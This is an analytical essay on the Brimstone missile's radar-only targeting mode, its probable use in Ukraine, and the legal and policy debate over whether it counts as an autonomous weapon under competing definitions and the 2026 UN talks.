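If the missiles used in spring 2022 had only radar seekers, Ukrainian crews could not mark a vehicle for them, and every missile had to find its target by its own search. The dates on the parts don't show which seeker the missiles had, because the RAF made Dual Mode Brimstone by fitting new seekers to existing missiles. A tail section from 2001 could belong to a missile with a laser seeker from 2008 or later.

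The missile's nose is better evidence of which version was used, because dual-mode missiles have a clear window there for the laser sensor, as a photograph published by Defense Media Network shows. The Armourer's Bench noticed a glint from a translucent nose in footage that surfaced in November 2022 and contrasted it with the missiles seen earlier in Ukraine. It identified the early remains as Brimstone 1, which CSIS lists with radar guidance only.

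Militarnyi's *Ukraine received Brimstone 2 missiles from UK*, by contrast, describes the first-generation missile as having both sensors. The Ukrainian outlet may be using "first generation" for everything before Brimstone 2, including the converted missiles. The first missiles photographed in Ukraine probably lacked laser sensors, but this conclusion rests on a few poor-quality images, and Britain has not confirmed it. It may not hold for every missile in those early deliveries.

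The RAF's only known radar-only attack used about two dozen missiles. Heappey promised Ukraine "hundreds" in the first deliveries, according to UK Defence Journal's *British Brimstone missiles filmed destroying Russian tanks*. If Ukraine did use radar-only mode, it probably used it more in a few months than Britain had in the missile's first 17 years of service, even if it fired only a fraction of the missiles promised.

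### Bronk's assessment

Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, called Brimstone the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon seen in the Ukraine war. He explains in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, an excerpt from a Telegraph article, that operators assign the missiles a "target grid", where the missiles find and destroy tanks or other vehicles. He was describing the first version of Brimstone, which experts believed Britain had sent to Ukraine.

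This agrees with the RAF's own accounts of what that version can do. Bronk also says that the missiles communicate with one another to avoid hitting the same target, but this is doubtful because, according to the RAF officer's 2006 account, they follow rules set before launch.

The footage neither confirms nor refutes his view of how Ukraine used them, because the launch videos do not show what the crew knew about the target or how large a search area they set. On 17 May the Ukrainian military released a clip of two vehicles being hit in quick succession, reportedly far behind the front line. Forces News' *British Brimstone missiles appear to destroy Russian tanks in Ukraine* treats both the missile type and the result as uncertain. A radar-guided salvo should produce two near-simultaneous hits, but so could separately aimed weapons. Someone was filming the vehicles, probably from a drone,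 so people may have found them and identified them as targets before the launch, leaving the missiles to select between the two.

No published field research traces a Ukrainian Brimstone attack from the crew's settings to the vehicle the missile hit. The Armourer's Bench wrote in 2022 that the crews' methods and the missile's effectiveness were not yet known. After Brimstone 2 arrived, crews could also use a laser held by soldiers or carried on an aircraft to guide the missile, so Bronk's description of the first version cannot be assumed to apply to all later attacks.

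His comparison may also be out of date. The RUSI page is undated, and the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes Russia and Ukraine racing to build drones that rely less on human operators, so even if Brimstone was the closest example when Bronk spoke, it may no longer be.

### Success rates and mistaken targets

MBDA claims a 98 per cent success rate in more than 300 combat shots over Afghanistan and Libya. Defense Media Network reports the same rate for more than 120 missiles fired in Libya, which would mean only two or three failures. Neither source defines success. The Libya figure may exclude the Sebha salvo. If it is included, nearly all of the salvo's missiles must have counted as successes, although the crews saw only seven or eight vehicles burning.

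Most of these shots used the laser, so the percentage mainly measures how reliably Brimstone hits what a person has marked. A missile that hit a vehicle its operator had misidentified could still count as a success. The figure therefore does not show how well the radar-only mode distinguishes tanks from other vehicles.

The closest thing to a public test of that ability took place at sea. In a description reproduced by Think Defence, MBDA says that missiles in autonomous radar mode destroyed three boats inside a "kill box" and left nearby neutral vessels undamaged. This appears to be the 2013 trial against three small boats. MBDA's description does not make clear whether the neutral vessels were also inside the box. If they were, the missiles had to tell them apart from the targets, which is much harder than ignoring vessels outside the boundary.

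The claims of Brimstone's success in Ukraine are all general. According to Forces News' *Brimstone 2*, the ministry has said that Ukrainian forces used the missile successfully against tanks and armoured vehicles. Grant Shapps told Parliament that Brimstones once forced Russian troops to abandon a river crossing, but gave no date, place or number of missiles.

At least one missile may have failed. The intact Brimstone photographed in May 2022 had either not yet been launched or had landed without exploding, in which case its self-destruct mechanism, one of the limits people set before launch, had not worked. The War Zone repeated a claim that Russian forces had captured such a missile. Think Defence notes that a capture report from that month, apparently the same one, was later found to be wrong.

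Neither Britain nor Ukraine has published how many of the missiles Ukraine fired, which mode it used, or how many hit. No public record shows how many hit the wrong target or what rules Ukrainian crews followed when they drew a search area. Britain has also not said whether it attached conditions to the radar-only mode, which its own rules barred its crews from using in Afghanistan.

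## The argument over whether Brimstone is an autonomous weapon

In an indirect radar-only attack, people choose the search area, the moment of launch and the types of vehicle to hit, and Brimstone selects the individual vehicle. Campaigners, lawyers and the Ministry of Defence can all accept that description and still disagree about whether the missile is an autonomous weapon. They disagree partly about what the term means and partly about whether the crew has decided enough by the time it fires.

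### What the definitions require

The broad definitions depend on what happens after launch. Marsh collects three early examples. In 2012, Human Rights Watch wrote of robots that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". The roboticist Noel Sharkey described a machine that moves through an open environment, selects targets and fires without human supervision. In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, referred to weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. According to Enemark in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, the US government had used almost the same wording since 2012, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used a close equivalent in 2021.

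The ministry's 2011 doctrine on unmanned aircraft defined autonomy much more narrowly. An autonomous system had to understand "higher level intent and direction" and work out for itself how to achieve the desired result. It would in effect be self-aware, and respond at least as well as a manned aircraft. The comparison with manned aircraft suggests that the ministry had future aircraft in mind, and no missile meets the definition.

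More recent texts add an exception for targets that people have already picked. The US directive has a separate "semi-autonomous" category for weapons meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A UN expert group in Geneva has a similar provision in its negotiating draft of 5 June 2026, which *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) analyses in detail. Under the draft, a weapon can be autonomous even if people defined the characteristics of its targets beforehand, but not if they determined "the specific target or group of targets".

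| Definition | Test | Brimstone in an indirect radar-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Selects targets and delivers force without human input | Autonomous, unless settings made before launch count as input |
| Sharkey, 2012 | Moves, selects and fires in an open environment without supervision | Autonomous |
| Heyns, 2013, and ICRC, 2021 | Selects and attacks without human intervention after activation | Autonomous |
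| Ministry of Defence, 2011 | Understands higher-level intent | Not autonomous |
| US directive and UN draft | As Heyns, except where people chose the specific target or group | Depends on what the crew knew |

Under the last row, the same missile can be autonomous in one attack and not in another. At Sebha in Libya, NATO had located a group of armoured vehicles and the crews fired at that group. In the attacks Bronk describes in Ukraine, crews fire into a grid square where they expect to find tanks, so they have determined only a type of target. Sari similarly argues that homing missiles in general start to resemble autonomous weapons once their settings allow the seeker to accept any member of a class within a search area. Some delegations complained in March 2026 that the draft might cover fire-and-forget missiles that armed forces already use lawfully.

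The RAF was less cautious about the word "autonomous", and its 2007 guide to its aircraft and weapons called Brimstone "fully autonomous", perhaps meaning only that the missile needed no help after launch. The 2011 doctrine said that Brimstone "probably" operated with some autonomy in certain environments, although the missile clearly did not meet the doctrine's own definition.

In 2018, Britain drew another distinction for the UN experts, between detecting a target and selecting one. It argued that Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, detects targets using parameters set by its controller, but cannot both detect and select them by its own reasoning. The same could be said of Brimstone's signature matching, but when the missile finds two matching tanks and attacks one, that is hard to call anything but selection, even if the rule it follows is very simple.

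### Marsh's problem for campaigners

Marsh wrote his brief for the Peace Research Institute Oslo in 2014, a year after the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He concluded that Brimstone crosses the threshold set by the campaign, Sharkey and Heyns, and considered what this would mean for a ban.

He argued that a threshold of human-like understanding would exclude all current technology and probably everything in the foreseeable future. A government could support a ban defined this way without giving anything up. The ministry's definition is also paradoxical, because it covers the machines to which campaigners' objection applies least. Campaigners object to armed robots because robots cannot make the ethical and contextual judgements that people make, but a machine with human-level understanding presumably could.

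The broad threshold makes autonomous weapons politically harder to ban. In Marsh's view, a disarmament campaign must show that a weapon causes unacceptable harm and persuade governments that they do not need it. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions made both arguments, whereas nuclear-armed states still think their weapons necessary. It is hard to call a weapon essential before anyone has built it, but Brimstone had already been in service for nine years, and the makers of the Norwegian Joint Strike Missile and MBDA's Exocet were also advertising missiles that could pick out ships.

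Marsh leaves campaigners two main options. They can keep the broad definition and try to convince governments that missiles like Brimstone are not essential, or they can negotiate an exemption for some weapons that cross the threshold. He thought they might be able to negotiate an exemption for pragmatic reasons, but called the decision difficult because it would create a loophole. Either way, they would have to interest the public in weapons that do not look like robots.

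British experience gives the first option some support, since the RAF has used laser guidance in nearly all its known Brimstone attacks. But most of those attacks were against small numbers of vehicles, by aircraft that could stay and watch. The radar was designed for a war against massed armour, which European governments have had more reason to prepare for since 2022.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that a definition of autonomous weapons can cover existing weapons without leading to a ban on all of them (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and would restrict the rest by type of target, duration and location. Brimstone would probably be restricted rather than prohibited, because it attacks vehicles and no public evidence suggests that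 it changes its targeting criteria in flight.

### Target profiles

A 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for the British campaign group Article 36 sets aside the dispute over the word "autonomous" and starts from a process common to landmines, missile defences and certain guided missiles. Sensors collect data, a machine analyses it, and the weapon applies force if the result meets certain conditions, which Moyes calls the target profile. A commander decides where and when an ordinary shell or bomb will apply force, but when a weapon uses a target profile, the commander decides what it should strike and the sensor data determine the place and time.

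In laser-only mode, Brimstone goes where a person is pointing a laser. In radar-only mode, it uses a stored signature as its target profile and can apply that profile only within the search area.

A target profile rarely matches the intended targets exactly. Moyes gives the example of a mine that is meant for soldiers but explodes under any weight over 10 kg. Brimstone's users intend to hit enemy armoured vehicles, but the missile's target signature could also fit a friendly tank of the same type or one that its crew has abandoned. It might not fit an enemy tank half hidden by a building. A narrower signature would reduce the risk of hitting unintended vehicles, but the missile would also fail to recognise more of its intended targets.

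Moyes also imagines a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. A commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles in mixed civilian and military traffic cannot judge the likely harm without knowing that civilian engines also fit the profile. Brimstone's target signatures are far more selective than engine heat, but the crew still needs to know which other vehicles might match them and how many are in the area, because even a low error rate produces many mistakes in heavy traffic.

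Moyes therefore proposes duties for users as well as limits on the technology. Users would have to understand the profile and control the location and duration of each attack. Brimstone does well on duration because it cannot circle and wait, and it destroys itself if it finds no target. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that hunts air-defence radars, can search for two and a half hours. Enemark objects that the Harpy's fixed limits on time and area do not make it sensitive to people who unexpectedly come near the target. Brimstone has the same weakness, but for a much shorter time. The size of its search area, however, depends on the crew's judgement and on rules that Britain has not published.

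### Has the crew decided enough?

There is a good case that choosing the area, the moment and the type of vehicle gives people enough control. The law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control of a weapon, as General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Joint Forces Command, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in June 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He thought human control essential for now, but only because machines still make mistakes. He also observed that people tend to compare new weapons with perfection instead of current practice.

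The relevant comparison for Brimstone might be an artillery barrage on the same grid square, which could not reject a bus as a target. An enemy tank is also an unusually clear military target. A school or a pickup truck may be a lawful target only because of who is using it that day, but a tank's status seldom changes so quickly. Because the missile's flight is short, crew information that was good at launch will probably still be good at impact. On this view, the crew has already made every judgement that needs a person, and the missile only has to take measurements.

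Sari's paper exposes a gap in that argument, although he does not discuss Brimstone. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. Sari divides this duty into four tasks:

- gathering information about the possible target
- assessing how reliable the information is
- deciding whether the target is a military objective in law
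- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed these checks, which he calls individuation.

The duty applies to the particular object rather than its category. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but that does not establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or a lorry.

Before an indirect attack, a Brimstone crew can establish that enemy tanks are lawful targets, but the seeker has to identify the individual vehicles because no one has found them yet. How well a machine can do this depends partly on what it measures. Sari contrasts the Harpy with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its emissions, the feature that defines the category, while the SPICE-250 uses learned visual features as a proxy. Brimstone's signatures are fixed in advance, like the Harpy's, but a vehicle's radar return, like the visual features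 the SPICE-250 uses, is only a proxy for its being an enemy tank that is still in use.

The rule against disproportionate civilian harm raises a similar difficulty, because the crew cannot weigh the harm from striking a particular tank before the missile has selected it. Sari sees three ways to comply. The weapon could send information back to a person, assess the harm itself, or break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. He considers current AI incapable of the necessary judgement. Brimstone has no publicly known data link, and nothing published suggests that it would abandon an attack on a tank because a bus had stopped beside it, which is a different function from rejecting the bus as a target. SPEAR 3's data link could bring an operator back into the decision if they receive enough information in time.

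With Brimstone, the crew must therefore do most of this work in advance, by choosing an area where no likely target has civilians nearby.

Sari argues that a machine may verify targets if it is reliable enough and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm, so he does not conclude that such weapons are unlawful. If people can feasibly verify targets with greater confidence, other things being equal, they must do so. The ICRC holds that only people may make the legal assessments, and that they must therefore assess all possible strikes when they activate the weapon. Sari replies that no one can verify a specific target before it exists as a specific target, so this position, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon illegal, which the ICRC does not claim.

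That condition matters for Brimstone because newer versions can also be guided by laser. A crew that can see a tank and safely mark it would struggle to justify using radar to select the target instead. Radar is easier to justify when the target is out of sight or air defences make it too dangerous to stay. Choosing the area, moment and vehicle type can then be sufficient, but only if the crew knows the area well enough to be confident that any vehicle the missile is likely to select is a lawful target.

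### The House of Lords inquiry

Several witnesses to the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, which began its inquiry in January 2023, discussed missiles broadly similar to Brimstone. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, said that radar-homing missiles in use since the 1980s would fit many current definitions of an autonomous weapon, and he saw this as a reason not to rush into adopting a definition. Professor Hugh Durrant-Whyte called modern missile systems "almost necessarily autonomous" because events happen so fast.

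Lubell was more worried about AI than about autonomy, since a landmine is autonomous in a crude sense. Hinds replied that the ICRC is concerned, with or without AI, that the user does not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. These positions lead to different views of Brimstone, which can select a target, although no public evidence shows that it uses machine learning. It is a minor case for someone who shares Lubell's concern, but the age of its technology makes little difference to the ICRC.

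In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts wrote that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a weapon operates autonomously, because they cannot verify what its operator did. He urged the ministry to publish more about how people and machines share the work, as the United States had done for a system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Even a breakdown of Brimstone's combat shots by guidance mode would help.

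By then the ministry had withdrawn its old definition. The last version, from 2017, still required a system to understand higher-level intent, and Watts reports that critics thought this was too demanding and put Britain out of step with other states. Deverell found it "slightly odd" to have a policy against possessing something without defining it. In 2023 Britain had no working definition at home, yet it joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles at the UN in Geneva. These used something close to the broad definition, referring to weapons able to identify, select and engage targets without further intervention.

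The committee reported in December 2023. Its members came from what Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) calls the core of Britain's political and security establishment. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) reports that the committee nevertheless called for human control at every stage from design to deployment, and found that the ministry had not lived up to its aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible".

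The committee recommended that the government adopt operational definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* quotes written evidence that a narrow definition could soon become outdated and hinder international talks, but the committee thought a future-proof definition was possible. "Partially autonomous" might suit Brimstone reasonably well, since people set the limits and the missile makes the final selection, but the definition would still have to distinguish radar-only attacks from laser-guided ones.

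The UK government welcomed the committee's report in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). The government said it was already acting responsibly, while critics said the reply merely confirmed the course it had chosen, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*. In April 2024 the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, told the Lords that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, and he rejected the call for a swift international agreement, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). The RAF had used the term "fully autonomous" for Brimstone in 2007, so both statements can be true only if the RAF and the minister meant different things by the term.

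MBDA's public statements are also ambiguous. The company said the missiles in its test against small boats operated in an autonomous radar mode, but it promotes Orchestrike for SPEAR by saying that a person remains in control. These statements are consistent only if control can mean setting limits in advance.

### British and international policy in 2026

Britain's main policy test is now whether a weapon has context-appropriate human involvement. In 2022 the ministry said it opposed systems operating without such involvement "throughout their lifecycle". Since the lifecycle includes design, the ministry could count both the engineers' choice of signatures and the crew's choice of search area as human involvement. But the policy was written for weapons that use AI, and the ministry has not made clear whether Brimstone's signature matching counts as AI. Sari criticises similar wording in the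 UN talks because it does not specify which tasks a machine may perform.

Britain has also given an assurance that covers only aircraft. The ministry's air power doctrine, updated in November 2022, states that Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft and does not intend to develop them. The Protector drone, now cleared to carry Brimstone, complies because a remote crew operates it, regardless of what the missile does after release.

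In May 2026 ministers and senior officers were reported to want to reopen the question of strikes without human approval. A Brimstone crew approves every attack by firing, but in an indirect radar-only attack no one approves the individual vehicle. A rule requiring human approval would restrict this capability, which the RAF has had since 2005, if it applied to each target but not if it applied only to the attack.

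In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published documents on the Digital Targeting Web, the ministry's planned network for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons. The documents concern an earlier stage of targeting. The network could affect where a crew sends a Brimstone and how recent the crew's information is, but it would not change how the seeker chooses between vehicles. Under Sari's distinction, software that informs a person's decision is not itself an autonomous weapon, even if its mistakes can lead to the wrong target.

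The UN talks could affect Brimstone more directly. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). If the experts keep the exception in their June draft, they will need to settle how precisely a crew must identify a "group of targets". A column that a drone is watching at launch would presumably qualify, but tanks reported in the area an hour earlier might not.
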